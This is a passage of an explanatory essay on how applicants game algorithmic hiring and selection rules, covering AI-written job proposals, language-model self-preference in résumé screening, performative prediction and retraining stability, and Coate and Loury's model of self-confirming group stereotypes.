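A gatekeeper that combines several kinds of information can also rely less on whatever is easiest to game. Milli and colleagues mention a social network that ranks pages. The number of likes may be informative about a page, but likes are easy to obtain, so the rule that is most accurate once people respond to it gives them little weight. In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2022), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik argue more generally that a decision-maker should commit to using such data less than its predictive value suggests, because people then have less reason to manipulate it and it becomes more informative.

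A small calculation shows the effect. Suppose a score would measure quality exactly if nobody gamed it. Applicants differ in quality and in how easily they can inflate the score, and these two traits are independent and vary to the same degree. Each applicant inflates the score in proportion to the weight the gatekeeper gives it. The table shows the average squared error in the gatekeeper's estimates of quality, compared with the error from ignoring the score.

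| Weight on the score | Share of score differences due to quality | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.59 | 74% | 29% |
| 0.74 | 65% | 37% |
| 1 | 50% | 100% |

A weight of 1 would be right if nobody responded to it, but because people do respond, it is no better than ignoring the score. The best weight is 0.59. But data on the applicants assessed under that weight would support a weight of 0.74, because at 0.59 people game less and the score predicts well. If the gatekeeper changed the weight to fit the data, people would game more and the error would rise from 29% to 37%. This is why Frankel and Kartik say the gatekeeper has to commit to the lower weight, even though its own data will keep supporting a higher one.

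The argument depends on people differing in their ability to game the assessment. If they all inflated their scores by the same amount, the gatekeeper could subtract it, much as the cutoff of 70 does when gaming is equally hard for every applicant.

### Publishing the rule or hiding it

Applicants couldn't game a rule they didn't know. In the example with one price, a gatekeeper with a secret cutoff of 60 would pass exactly the 400 qualified people, and nobody would spend anything. Even if one applicant in five found out the cutoff, only 20 unqualified people would get in. On those figures, a secret cutoff is better than a published cutoff of 70, which costs qualified people 55.

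Hardt and colleagues doubt that a rule will stay secret, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. They accept that secrecy may sometimes be necessary for good predictions. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favours insiders who know how the system works. If the one applicant in five who learns the rule usually has a friend at the firm, secrecy has the same effect as making it harder for some applicants than for others to polish their applications.

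Secrecy also leads people to guess. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), applicants who can't see the rule estimate it from data, such as what they observe about other applicants, and respond to their estimate. Suppose the gatekeeper expects gaming and sets a secret cutoff of 70, but applicants believe it is 65. Those with true scores of 55 to 64 pay to reach 65 and are rejected. Those with scores of 65 to 69 do nothing because they think they are safe, and they are rejected too. The gatekeeper rejects all 100 qualified people between 60 and 69, and applicants have spent 55 for nothing.

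The strongest argument for publishing selection criteria is that people can't work towards a standard they don't know. If that work would make applicants better qualified, employers lose the benefit by hiding the criteria. They can often publish the information that helps people become qualified and withhold what only helps them score higher, as exam boards do when they publish the syllabus and hide the questions. An employer can say that it tests spreadsheet skills without saying which formulas will come up. It has less to gain from publishing the phrases its software looks for in a CV, since knowing them makes nobody better at the job.

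### When good writing costs nothing

AI has most clearly changed the cost of gaining a point in written applications. Michael Spence argued in 1973 that a costly action can reveal ability if it costs able people less. In the cutoff example, if each point cost qualified people 0.1 and unqualified people 0.2, a cutoff of 65 would pass all the qualified people and no one else, and would cost the qualified only 15 instead of 55. Unequal costs help here because they differ by ability, whereas in the model of Hu and colleagues they harm people because they differ by group. If points cost nothing for anyone, everyone can reach any cutoff and the score reveals nothing about who is qualified.

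Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, looked for this change on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace where people bid for short jobs and send a written proposal with each bid. They studied about 61,000 coding jobs and 2.7 million applications from 2021 to mid-2024, using a language model to rate how well proposals fitted the job advert on a scale from 0 to 18. Before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, a proposal rated one standard deviation higher raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Workers who spent longer on a proposal tailored it better and were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Reading the advert and writing the proposal took only about a minute and a half on average.

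In April 2023 the platform introduced a tool that writes proposals. Proposals written with it later scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all proposals before ChatGPT. By the spring and summer of 2024, the same relative improvement in tailoring was worth only $15 to employers, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish with five stars. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted this almost as well as before, but employers can't see that time. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower. Scores varied more than before, but employers could no longer learn much about a worker from the differences.

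Employers apparently took time to adjust, since they still paid some premium for tailored proposals after tailoring had stopped predicting results. These comparisons cover only workers who were hired. Someone hired despite a weak proposal probably had other strengths, which makes proposals look less informative than they are, both before and after ChatGPT.

Galdin and Silbert simulated the market as it was before ChatGPT, except that proposals carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they did badly when employers had little to compare except price. Employers lost almost nothing, because average wages fell by 5%. Real employers still gave proposals some weight in 2024, so the simulation describes an extreme case.

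Writing help can also make an application more informative. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton, whose work Galdin and Silbert cite as contrary evidence, found that algorithmic help with résumés led to better writing and more hiring. Clear writing may help an employer see what a candidate can do. If so, the effect of an AI tool depends on whether employers used the writing to judge the applicant's effort or only read it for the facts.

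The employers on Freelancer.com were people. When a language model assesses résumés instead, it tends to favour its own writing, as in the simulated shortlists described earlier. For those simulations, *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* took résumés written before language models were in wide use and had the models rewrite only the summary at the top. Candidates whose summary came from the model assessing them were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified candidates who had written their own. Rewriting the summary this way is purely gaming, because it leaves the candidate's qualifications unchanged.

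Better prose does not explain the whole advantage. In paired comparisons that controlled for writing quality, the larger models picked their own version of a summary over the human one about 84% to 91% of the time. Telling GPT-4o to ignore who wrote the text reduced its rate from 91% to about 80%, and a majority vote with two small models that had little such bias reduced it to 65%. An employer can therefore reduce the benefit of this kind of gaming without changing the cutoff. The models date from 2024 and were given only the summaries, so the size of the effect in a current hiring system could be quite different.

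Applicants who don't know which model an employer uses can't safely guess which model's writing it will prefer. GPT-4o, for example, preferred summaries written by DeepSeek-V3 to its own.

### Guessing what an AI wants

In *AI assessment changes human behavior*, Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025) studied what people do when they know only that an AI will assess them. Across 12 studies with 13,342 participants, people described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive for an AI than for a human assessor. In one study, participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how analytically they approach tasks. The average was 5.42 when nobody was going to assess them, 5.60 for a human assessor and 5.85 for an AI, so people also adjusted for human assessors, but less.

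The effect appeared in behaviour as well as in ratings. In another study, 1,789 people ranked eight traits by how well each one described them, knowing that the result would decide whether they joined a research pool. Those who expected an algorithm to judge them ranked analytical traits higher. The differences were small in most of the studies, but they can matter near a cutoff. If a job required an average rating above 6 on the seven-point scale, 27% of participants would pass if an AI assessed them but not if a human did. Part of that figure probably reflects ordinary inconsistency, because participants answered twice, at least four days apart.

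The cause seems to be participants' belief that an AI would value analytical traits more than a human would, although the researchers had given them no information about its criteria. When participants first wrote down reasons why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the effect disappeared. When they wrote down a reason why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition, they ranked analytical traits slightly lower than people facing a human assessor did. Knowing more about AI made no significant difference to the effect, so general education about AI may not correct the belief.

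The standard model leaves out this response because it assumes that people know the rule and make the effort to change only if it raises their score. Podimata's survey of the field, *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), notes that people seldom have full information about the rule and finds no agreed way to model what they do instead. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for people who don't know the rule or which efforts lead to which results. The participants of Goergen and colleagues were mistaken, or at least guessing, about the rule. By contrast, freelancers who let a tool write their proposals were responding to a real drop in the effort of writing, and an applicant who used the employer's own model would have gained a real advantage in the simulations.

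People may adapt to being assessed by AI even when no AI is involved. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants who had just completed a game-based assessment by a Dutch start-up, which hadn't told them who or what had assessed them. Most suspected an algorithm, and those who suspected it more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more. According to Rotterdam School of Management (2025), where one of the researchers works, the start-up's software doesn't use AI. The applicants may still have been right that an algorithm scored them, since an algorithm needn't use AI, but they had no information about what would earn a high score.

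An applicant who guesses wrong about what an AI system rewards can hurt both themselves and the employer. If a care home's system looks for patience and warmth, an applicant who plays these down to seem more analytical lowers their own score, and the care home may lose a good carer. The same tactic can help an applicant game a system that does reward analytical traits.

Laws such as the EU's AI Act and New York City's Local Law 144 include requirements to tell people about AI assessment, and Goergen and colleagues point out that this makes applicants more aware of it. If an employer says only that it uses AI, applicants guess the criteria from their beliefs about AI. Anne-Kathrin Klesse, one of the researchers, therefore advises employers to disclose the criteria too and to check regularly whether applicants have changed their behaviour. Applicants who know the real criteria can game them,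 as the standard model predicts. Before disclosing the criteria, an employer should make sure that the easiest way to meet them is to become better at the job.

People also take time to learn a rule, even a published one. Milli and colleagues describe self-published romance authors swapping tips in private chat groups on how to game Amazon's recommendations. The researchers suggest that a gatekeeper should start with the cutoff that suits people who don't respond to the rule, then raise it gradually as applicants learn. In the example, the cutoff would start at 60 and move towards 70 only as people learn to buy points. A gatekeeper that started at 70 would turn away qualified people who didn't know they needed to do anything.

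## Retraining, stable models and optimal models

A gatekeeper whose applicants keep changing will usually retrain its model on the latest data. Applicants then respond to the new model, so its training data soon go out of date too. Perdomo and colleagues developed the theory of performative prediction to work out whether repeated retraining ever settles on a stable model, and whether that model is a good one.

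### Stable and optimal

Let θ stand for a model's settings, such as a cutoff or the weights on exam marks and experience. Let z stand for one person's record, which consists of features x (the marks and the experience) and an outcome y (later job performance). The distribution map D gives the population D(θ) that results from using the model θ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how wrong the model is about one person, often as the squared difference between the predicted and the actual outcome. Performative risk is then

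PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over the people z in D(θ).

The model appears twice in this formula, because it makes the predictions and also shapes the people it makes them about. The decoupled risk separates the two roles:

DPR(θ, θ′) = the average of ℓ(z; θ′) over the people z in D(θ).

The decoupled performative risk, DPR(θ, θ′), is the error that a model θ′ would make on people who have responded to θ. A model θ is performatively stable if no θ′ has a lower DPR(θ, θ′) than θ itself, so retraining on the people who have responded to θ returns the same model. It is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, PR, which is the error a model makes on the people who have responded to it.

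The score that applicants can inflate, from the previous section, shows the difference between stable and optimal models. The optimal weight on that score was 0.59, but the weight that best fit the data collected while using it was 0.74. If the gatekeeper keeps retraining on new data, the weight goes from 0.74 to 0.65, then to 0.71, and eventually settles at 0.68. That weight is stable, but its error is 32%, compared with 29% at the optimal weight.

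A gatekeeper can check whether its model is stable by testing alternatives on its current applicants. It can't check optimality this way because, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, it would have to know how each alternative performs on the population that alternative would produce. To find out, an employer or a visa office would have to try rules on real people and wait for them to respond. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradict the model even when a better one exists.

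### Retraining against gaming

Strategic classification is a special case of this framework. The distribution map starts from a base population, and each person with features x chooses the new features x′ that maximise u(x′, θ) − c(x′, x), where u is what the person gains from the model's assessment of x′ and c is the time or money the change takes. Their outcome y stays the same. The best rule a gatekeeper can publish is then the performatively optimal model.

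Retraining can stop well short of the optimal model. In the earlier example, people with a true score of 60 or more are qualified, and anyone will add up to 10 points to pass. The gatekeeper starts with a cutoff of 60. Each year it finds out who was qualified and changes the cutoff only if another one would have made fewer mistakes on that year's applicants.

In the first year, 100 unqualified people raise their scores to exactly 60, a score that 10 qualified people also have. A cutoff of 61 would have rejected all 110 and been wrong about only 10, so the gatekeeper moves to 61. Applicants now aim for 61, and the cutoff keeps rising by a point a year until it reaches 65. Then 60 qualified and 50 unqualified people score exactly 65, so on these data a higher cutoff would make more mistakes. The gatekeeper stays at 65 and makes 50 mistakes a year, although it would make none at 70. It can't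 learn this from its data because nobody has yet responded to a cutoff of 70.

### The coin example

In this cutoff example, the optimal model is clearly the more accurate one, and the main objection to it is the effort it requires of qualified people. An example from Perdomo and colleagues raises a deeper problem. It uses a coin whose bias depends on the forecast, but it is easier to picture as two groups of applicants, a stronger one with x = 1 and a weaker one with x = −1. The model predicts that a person will succeed with probability ½ + θx, while the actual probability is ½ + μx + εθx.

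μ is how far each group's success rate would be from 50% without a model, θ is how far apart the model places the groups, and ε is how strongly people's outcomes follow the predictions. In this example, μ and ε are both 0.2. Without a model, 70% of the stronger group and 30% of the weaker group succeed. Predictions then push the groups further apart, perhaps because employers train the people they expect to do well and neglect the others.

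| Model | θ | Predicted success, weaker group | Actual success, weaker group | Actual success, stronger group | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prediction for everyone | 0 | 50% | 30% | 70% | 0.25 |
| Feedback ignored | 0.2 | 30% | 26% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 25% | 25% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 16.7% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |

An analyst who ignores feedback fits the original rates of 70% and 30% and gets θ = 0.2. Once this model is in use, the rates become 74% and 26%, so retraining gives 0.24, then 0.248. Each round replaces θ with μ + εθ, so θ converges to μ/(1 − ε), or 0.25. The performative risk is ¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ², which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or 0.333.

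The optimal model's predictions are further from the actual success rates than the stable model's. It predicts that 16.7% of the weaker group will succeed when 23.3% do, while the stable model predicts 25%, which matches the rate that follows from its use. The optimal model still has the lower average error because it makes people's outcomes easier to predict. Outcomes are hardest to predict for people with a 50% chance of success, and the optimal model moves both groups' chances further from 50%.

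Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these two effects, which they call learning and steering. Learning means fitting the current population better, and steering means moving the population to where errors are smaller. If a gatekeeper switches from the stable model to the optimal one, its error on the current population rises from 0.1875 to 0.1944. The population's response then lowers the error by 0.0111, which is more than the initial rise.

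This makes the lowest error a doubtful goal for a gatekeeper. In the example, reaching it means driving the weaker group's success rate from 30% down to about 23%. The employer gains only better forecasts. If the groups are the same size, half of all applicants succeed under every model in the table.

The model with the lowest error can leave people slightly worse off, even when predictions help them. Suppose a low prediction leads to extra training, so that ε is −0.2. In the weaker group, 33.3% succeed under the stable model and 32.9% under the optimal model. Training moves the group's success rate towards 50%, where outcomes are harder to predict, so the optimal model, which minimises error, gives the group slightly less training.

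When groups respond strongly to predictions, reaching the lowest error can require predicting a difference that did not exist beforehand. Suppose two groups are identical, each with a 50% success rate, and ε is 0.8. Retraining leads to the stable model, θ = 0, which correctly predicts 50% for everyone and has a risk of 0.25. The lowest possible risk is 0.10. The gatekeeper reaches it by picking either group and predicting that all its members will succeed and that everyone in the other group will fail. The success rates then become 90% and 10%. The stable model has the highest performative risk in this example, and it is also the only model that treats the identical groups alike. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves more generally that a model can match the outcomes it causes, even within finely divided groups, and still have the highest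 performative risk.

A stable model is sometimes also optimal. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a forecast of travel time on a road that drivers avoid when the forecast is long. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in dry weather, rain would add 12, and each forecast minute above 30 keeps enough cars away to save 0.2 minutes. A forecast of 40 minutes for rainy days is then exactly right. This stable forecast is also optimal because weather and traffic completely determine the travel time, so there is no error left to reduce by steering drivers. In hiring, some error remains because applicants who look the same on paper turn out differently.

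### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles if three conditions hold. They concern how strongly the population responds and what shape the loss has.

- The distribution map is ε-sensitive. If two models differ by a distance d, the populations they bring about differ by at most εd. The distance between populations is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average change in people's records that would turn one population into the other.
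- The loss is γ-strongly convex. Plotted against θ, it curves upwards by at least γ everywhere, so it has a single, clearly marked lowest point.
- The loss is β-smooth. Its slope changes by at most β for each unit of change in a person's record or in θ.

If εβ/γ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and repeated retraining approaches it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ.

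If the deployed model changes by a distance d, the population moves by at most εd, which changes the slope of the average loss at any given θ by at most βεd. Because the loss curves upwards by at least γ, its lowest point, which is the retrained model, shifts by at most βεd/γ. Two models that start a distance d apart are therefore at most εβ/γ times d apart after retraining. Retraining leaves the stable model unchanged, so if εβ/γ is below 1, retraining any other model moves it closer to the stable one.

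In the coin example β and γ are equal, so the factor is ε. Each round reduces the distance from the stable model to a fifth of what it was, from 0.05 to 0.01 to 0.002. Convergence is much slower with a factor of 0.9, where a gatekeeper would need 44 rounds to reduce the distance to a hundredth of its starting value. A university that retrains once a year would need 44 years, which is longer than most admissions rules last.

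Retraining can settle even when the theorem's condition is not met. Perdomo and colleagues simulated lending using records of 18,357 borrowers. Only the weakest borrower response they tried met the condition, but retraining also settled under some stronger ones. It never settled when borrowers responded very strongly.

A hiring system could fail to settle in much the same way. In the earlier example of a score that applicants can inflate, suppose applicants now differ three times as much in how easily they can inflate it as they do in quality. If the gatekeeper refits its weight on the score each year to the latest applicants, the weight ends up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. When the weight is 0.87, applicants game the score so much that it is a poor guide to their quality, so the gatekeeper cuts the weight to 0.13 the next year. Applicants then game the score less, it becomes informative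 again, and the gatekeeper raises the weight back to 0.87. In the years with the higher weight, the gatekeeper's error is about five times what it would be if it ignored the score.

A stable weight exists in this case, at 0.40, but annual retraining moves away from it. A gatekeeper that moved only halfway to the newly fitted weight each year would reach the stable weight from 0.87 in two steps. Partial updates like this work when retraining overshoots. They don't work when the response keeps pushing predictions further in one direction, for example when each increase in a prediction raises the outcome by more than the increase itself. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that once εβ/γ reaches 1, in some cases gradual updates fail however small they are.

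There may also be no stable model. Suppose a ministry forecasts the share of teaching posts that will stay empty. If the forecast is at least half, it recruits abroad and fills them all. Otherwise it does nothing and they all stay empty. A forecaster who copies last year's result will alternate between 0 and 1 and be completely wrong every year. The forecast with the lowest squared error is ½, which is always wrong by half. This example, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, breaks the sensitivity condition because a tiny change in the forecast can reverse the outcome. They also show that if the loss is not strongly convex, retraining can cycle forever even when people barely respond, because a tiny change in the data can move the best model from one extreme to the other.

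When the conditions do hold, Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between the stable model and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in a person's record. So if people respond weakly, a gatekeeper that simply retrains will end up with nearly the lowest error available. The bound is loose for stronger responses. In the coin example it is 0.4, although θ only ranges from 0 to 1 and the actual distance is 0.083.

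A gatekeeper also has to decide how often to deploy an updated model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare deploying after every new record with collecting many records before each deployment. In their experiments, deploying after every record did better when the population responded weakly to the model, and waiting did better when it responded strongly. Waiting also requires fewer deployments, which helps where applicants need new guidance each time the rule changes.

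### Populations with memory

The population a model brings about depends partly on the models that came before it. The theory so far leaves this out and assumes that a given model always brings about the same population. This implies that if an immigration authority replaced its points table and later restored it, the original pool of applicants would return. But a student who took a degree because it earned points still has it after the points disappear, and a family that has moved abroad doesn't move back just because the rules have changed. Students also choose degrees years before they apply, and the rules may be quite different by then.

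*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) replaces the distribution map with a transition map, which gives the next population from both the current population and the deployed model. In one of its examples, a fixed share of the population responds to the current model each round and the rest stays as it was.

In the coin example, suppose a quarter of people respond each year. If an employer introduces the model with θ = 0.2, the weaker group's success rate will fall from 30% to 29% in the first year, and eventually to 26% if the employer keeps the model. An employer that evaluated the model after one year would find only a quarter of the eventual effect and might conclude that applicants hardly respond. Retraining still leads to the same stable model, but the sixteenth version is only as close to it as the third version was without memory.

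Memory can also stop retraining from settling. Brown and colleagues give an example in which each year's outcome is 1 plus ε times the prediction plus ε times the previous outcome. The last term is the memory. If ε is 0.6 and that term is left out, retraining settles at a prediction of 2.5. With the term included, each change in the prediction is 1.2 times as large as the one before, and the predictions grow without limit.

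Last year's effect feeds into this year's, so raising the prediction by 1 raises the outcome by 0.6 in the first year but by 1.5 in the long run, since 0.6/(1 − 0.6) = 1.5. Retraining settles only if the long-run response is weak enough, which gives the condition that Brown and colleagues prove, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. When β = γ, ε has to be below ½, compared with below 1 for a population without memory. A gatekeeper that judges from the first year's response whether its system will settle could therefore be wrong.

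A model is judged here by its long-run loss, which is its error on the population that would eventually form if the gatekeeper never changed the model. Stable and optimal models are again close when the population responds weakly to the model, though the bound on their distance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − ε).

Some groups hear about a new rule before others. Brown and colleagues simulated this with three groups of loan applicants, one that responded at once, one that responded a round late and one that responded two rounds late. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received about 2.4% more favourable predictions than the slowest. Retraining only every third round, so that everybody had time to catch up, reduced the gap to about 2.1%. The gap then closed as the model settled. It would presumably reopen whenever a gatekeeper substantially changed its rule.

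These results still assume that, under any model that stays in place, the population eventually reaches the same state wherever it began. That may be a reasonable approximation for CV wording, which people can change in an afternoon, but it is less convincing for migration, where family ties to one generation of arrivals affect who follows. Brown and colleagues say that there is no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone how sensitive it is, and they advise reading their theorems as conditional statements. Read that way, the theorems imply that retraining is sensible if the world doesn't respond too strongly.

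### Stability without knowing the response

A 2026 result from online learning, the study of algorithms that update a model one record at a time, requires no assumption about how people respond. An algorithm's regret is its total loss over T rounds minus the total loss that the best single model, chosen in hindsight, would have had on the same records. Many standard algorithms, including common forms of gradient descent, are "no-regret", meaning their regret per round shrinks towards zero.

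Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that any no-regret algorithm leads to stability, provided that the gatekeeper uses a mixture of models, keeping all the models the algorithm has produced and picking one at random each time. On average, no single model's error on the population that the mixture brings about would be lower than the mixture's by more than the regret per round. The proof relies on the no-regret guarantee holding even if an opponent chooses each record after seeing the current model, so the guarantee also covers applicants who respond to the model.

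Retraining on all past records, instead of only the latest ones, is one such algorithm when the loss is strongly convex. In the teaching-posts example, a forecaster who starts at 0 and averages every past result forecasts 1, then ½, ⅓, ½, ⅖ and ½, and stays ever closer to ½ instead of alternating between 0 and 1. In the inflated-score example, pooling the data from all years brings the weight to 0.40, whereas refitting to the latest year made it swing endlessly.

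The result matters for gatekeepers because they use cutoffs, which can break the assumption in earlier theorems that people's outcomes vary smoothly with the model. Farina and Perdomo give the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a threshold. Students just below the threshold are markedly more likely to graduate than those just above it. Mixtures also avoid a computational obstacle. A 2026 result by Anagnostides and colleagues, which Farina and Perdomo cite, shows that finding a single stable model can be intractable when εβ/γ is above 1, even if one exists.

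They extend the theorem to populations with any kind of memory and to several gatekeepers whose decisions affect the same people. Earlier results for several gatekeepers needed a condition that became harder to meet as the number of gatekeepers grew. The new result requires only that each gatekeeper use a no-regret algorithm.

But low regret is a weak standard when people respond to the model. It compares a model with others on the people who have already responded to it, without accounting for how people would have responded to the others. The gatekeeper stuck at a cutoff of 65 has no regret, since no other cutoff would have done better on its applicants, but it still makes 50 avoidable mistakes a year. Brown and colleagues had already noted that regret lacks a clear interpretation in such settings. Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions would also make stable models optimal.

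Mixtures also raise a practical problem in selection, because the theorem assumes that people respond to the particular model that assesses them. That is plausible for students who receive help because of a prediction. But an applicant who spends two years preparing doesn't know which model will assess them, so they would have to prepare for the whole mixture, and the proof doesn't cover that response. Many people would also object to being assessed by a randomly chosen model, though a gatekeeper could change models from year to year instead of from person to person.

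### Learning from a sample

Most of these results describe a gatekeeper that knows its whole population. A real gatekeeper has a limited number of past cases and often tries a new system in one region or department before extending it. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model trained on such a sample will do on everyone else when both the sample and the wider population respond to the model.

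They find a trade-off between changing people and learning about them. Their bound on a model's extra error grows with the share of people in the sample whose records change in response to predictions. In the worst case, the people in the sample behave as predicted and everyone else does the opposite, so a pilot would appear to succeed but the full launch would fail. A milder version could occur in hiring if pilot applicants trust a new assessment and answer it candidly, while later applicants have read online how to beat it.

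Rodemann and colleagues illustrate the bound with German employment records. Job centres can use predictions of long-term unemployment to decide who gets training, and training then changes who stays unemployed. Of 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 (3%) had at least one change in their records two weeks later. From this the researchers calculate, with 95% confidence, that a retrained model's error on the whole population would exceed its error on the sample by at most 0.3. Nearly all of that margin, 0.29, comes from the 3% whose records changed.

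A margin of 0.3 is large, since giving everybody a 50% chance scores only 0.69 on the same measure of error. The true difference is probably much smaller, because the bound covers any response that is not too abrupt, including very unlikely ones. The records also contain no actual predictions, so the changes include those that had other causes. The calculation shows how little a gatekeeper can guarantee without knowing anything about why people respond.

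They advise keeping the model trained before anyone responded, because it has the tightest guarantee, and using later samples to estimate how strongly people respond. This requires outcome data for everyone in the sample. Job centres have this data because they keep records on people whether or not they offer them training, but an employer rarely learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

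## How beliefs about a group can confirm themselves

An employer could know how every applicant would turn out and still be wrong about what a group is capable of. If it expects few people in the group to be qualified, it will set them a strict standard, so qualifying may not be worth the effort for them. Few of them then qualify, as the employer expected. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, a state in which a gatekeeper's belief about a group leads the group to act in ways that keep the belief true.

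The standard account is *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, by the economists Coate and Loury (1993). In their model, people first decide whether to make the effort to become qualified, for instance by working hard at school. Employers can't see who is qualified. They see each person's group and an imperfect signal, such as a test result, and they set a standard for each group. A good result is more likely to be a fluke in a group with a lower base rate of qualified people, so employers who believe a group's base rate is low ask for a better result. People anticipate the standard and qualify if doing so improves their chances enough to be worth the effort.

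### Two standards for identical groups

Suppose that passing is worth 1 to an applicant and that applicants' costs of qualifying are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The gatekeeper gains 1 from a qualified hire and loses 1 from an unqualified one. It can use a strict standard, which passes 30% of qualified people and 5% of unqualified people, or a lenient one, which passes 90% and 30%.

Under the strict standard, qualifying raises a person's chance of passing by 25 percentage points, so it is worthwhile for the quarter of the group whose cost of qualifying is below 0.25. Under the lenient standard, it raises the chance by 60 points, and 60% of the group qualify.

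| | Group facing the strict standard | Group facing the lenient standard |
|---|---|---|
| Share who qualify | 25% | 60% |
| Share who pass | 11% | 66% |
| Precision | 67% | 82% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 82% |
| Accuracy if the gatekeeper tried the other standard on the same people | 75% | 56% |
| Gatekeeper's earnings per 1,000 people | 37.5 | 420 |

The gatekeeper has no reason to change either standard. Out of 1,000 people with a base rate of 25%, the lenient standard would pass 225 qualified and 225 unqualified people and earn nothing, so the strict one is better. The lenient standard is better when the base rate exceeds about 29%, and at 60% the strict standard would earn only 160. Two groups with the same abilities and the same costs can therefore have different base rates permanently, one at 25% and the other at 60%. Both standards are also performatively stable, since each is more accurate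 than the other on the population it produces.

An accuracy audit would find nothing wrong, because the gatekeeper correctly believes that a quarter of the first group is qualified. If the auditor tried the lenient standard on the same applicants, accuracy would fall from 79% to 75%. The audit would not count the people who would have qualified if they had expected the lenient standard. Coate and Loury point out that an observer would be wrong to attribute the gap to the group's inherent limits, since group membership predicts productivity only because employers expect it to.

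Coate and Loury prove that when a group has several self-confirming equilibria, employers and workers are both better off in those with higher base rates. A state worse than 25% is also possible. If gatekeepers believe that no one in a group is qualified, they pass no one, so no one has a reason to qualify.

### What one employer can do

An employer that understood this might still be unable to fix it alone. In the model, people decide whether to qualify before they know which employer they will meet, so one employer's standard hardly affects their decision. If one employer in ten switched to the lenient standard, the base rate would rise from 25% to 28.5%. The lenient standard earns more only above 29%, so that employer would earn less than its strict competitors and would probably switch back. If employers with about 13% of the jobs switched together, the base rate would pass 29%, and all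 the other employers would want to follow.

Requiring gatekeepers to use one standard for both groups would also work in this example. The gatekeeper would choose the lenient standard as long as the low group made up less than about 87% of applicants, and both groups would then reach 60%. Coate and Loury set this remedy aside because a regulator can't see everything an employer knows about an applicant. Regulators could check a scoring model more easily than a recruiter's judgement, though a model can infer a person's group from other data, such as the name of a school.

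### Quotas and subsidies

Coate and Loury therefore study a quota that requires employers to pass the same share of each group. Suppose that the group in which 25% qualify is a small minority. The gatekeeper passes 66% of the majority, so it must also pass 66% of the minority. The lenient standard would pass only 45% of them, so the gatekeeper must also pass some who fail it. Qualifying still raises a person's chance of passing by more than it did under the strict standard, and 37% of the next cohort qualify. That is above the 29% needed for the gatekeeper to choose the lenient standard on its own, so if the quota ended then, the share who qualify would still rise to 60% and stay there.

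Employers' beliefs about a group can affect how many of its members qualify for a job. In an example based on one of Coate and Loury's, a test has three results: pass, fail and unclear. Of the qualified, 70% pass and 30% get an unclear result. Of the unqualified, 80% fail and 20% get an unclear result. Getting the job is worth 0.7 to a candidate, and an employer gains 2 from a qualified hire and loses 3 from an unqualified one. If employers reject people with unclear results, 49% of a group qualify, and if they accept them, 56% do. Employers gain by accepting them only when more than half the group is qualified, so one group can stay at 49% and another at 56%, and employers' beliefs about both groups are confirmed. A quota can also weaken the incentive to qualify.

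Employers now have to hire the same share of both groups. If the group in which 49% qualify makes up less than about 9% of the workforce, the cheapest way to comply is to hire some of its members who clearly failed the test. Some people can then get the job without qualifying, so fewer try to qualify. The share of the group that qualifies falls to 44%, and employers hire about a fifth of those who fail. Employers would go back to the strict standard as soon as the quota ended.

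The original incentive was weaker in the first example. The strict standard there gave people so little reason to qualify that even a standard with many exceptions was an improvement. In the second example, the strict standard already gave nearly as strong an incentive as the lenient one, so the exceptions weakened the incentive more than the leniency strengthened it. Coate and Loury's rule of thumb is that a quota will end the stereotype if the test reveals little about who is qualified, or if qualifying is a poor investment for the average person even under the most encouraging standard. Neither condition is necessary, and the first example doesn't meet either one.

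Coate and Loury prefer paying workers to paying employers. In the two-standard example, a bonus of 0.2 to each member of the low group who gets the job would raise the base rate from 25% to 30%, enough for the gatekeeper to switch to the lenient standard, and the bonus could then end. A subsidy of 0.15 to the gatekeeper for each hire from the group would also work, but a large one would backfire. With a subsidy of 0.7, the gatekeeper would at first use the lenient standard and 60% would qualify. At that base rate it would earn most by passing everyone, so nobody in the next cohort would qualify. The gatekeeper loses 0.3 on each unqualified hire even after the subsidy, so it would then pass no one, and the group would be stuck in the worst state. A bonus to workers can't help a group there, because its members don't expect to get the job. They think a quota may be the only way to get the group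 out of that state.

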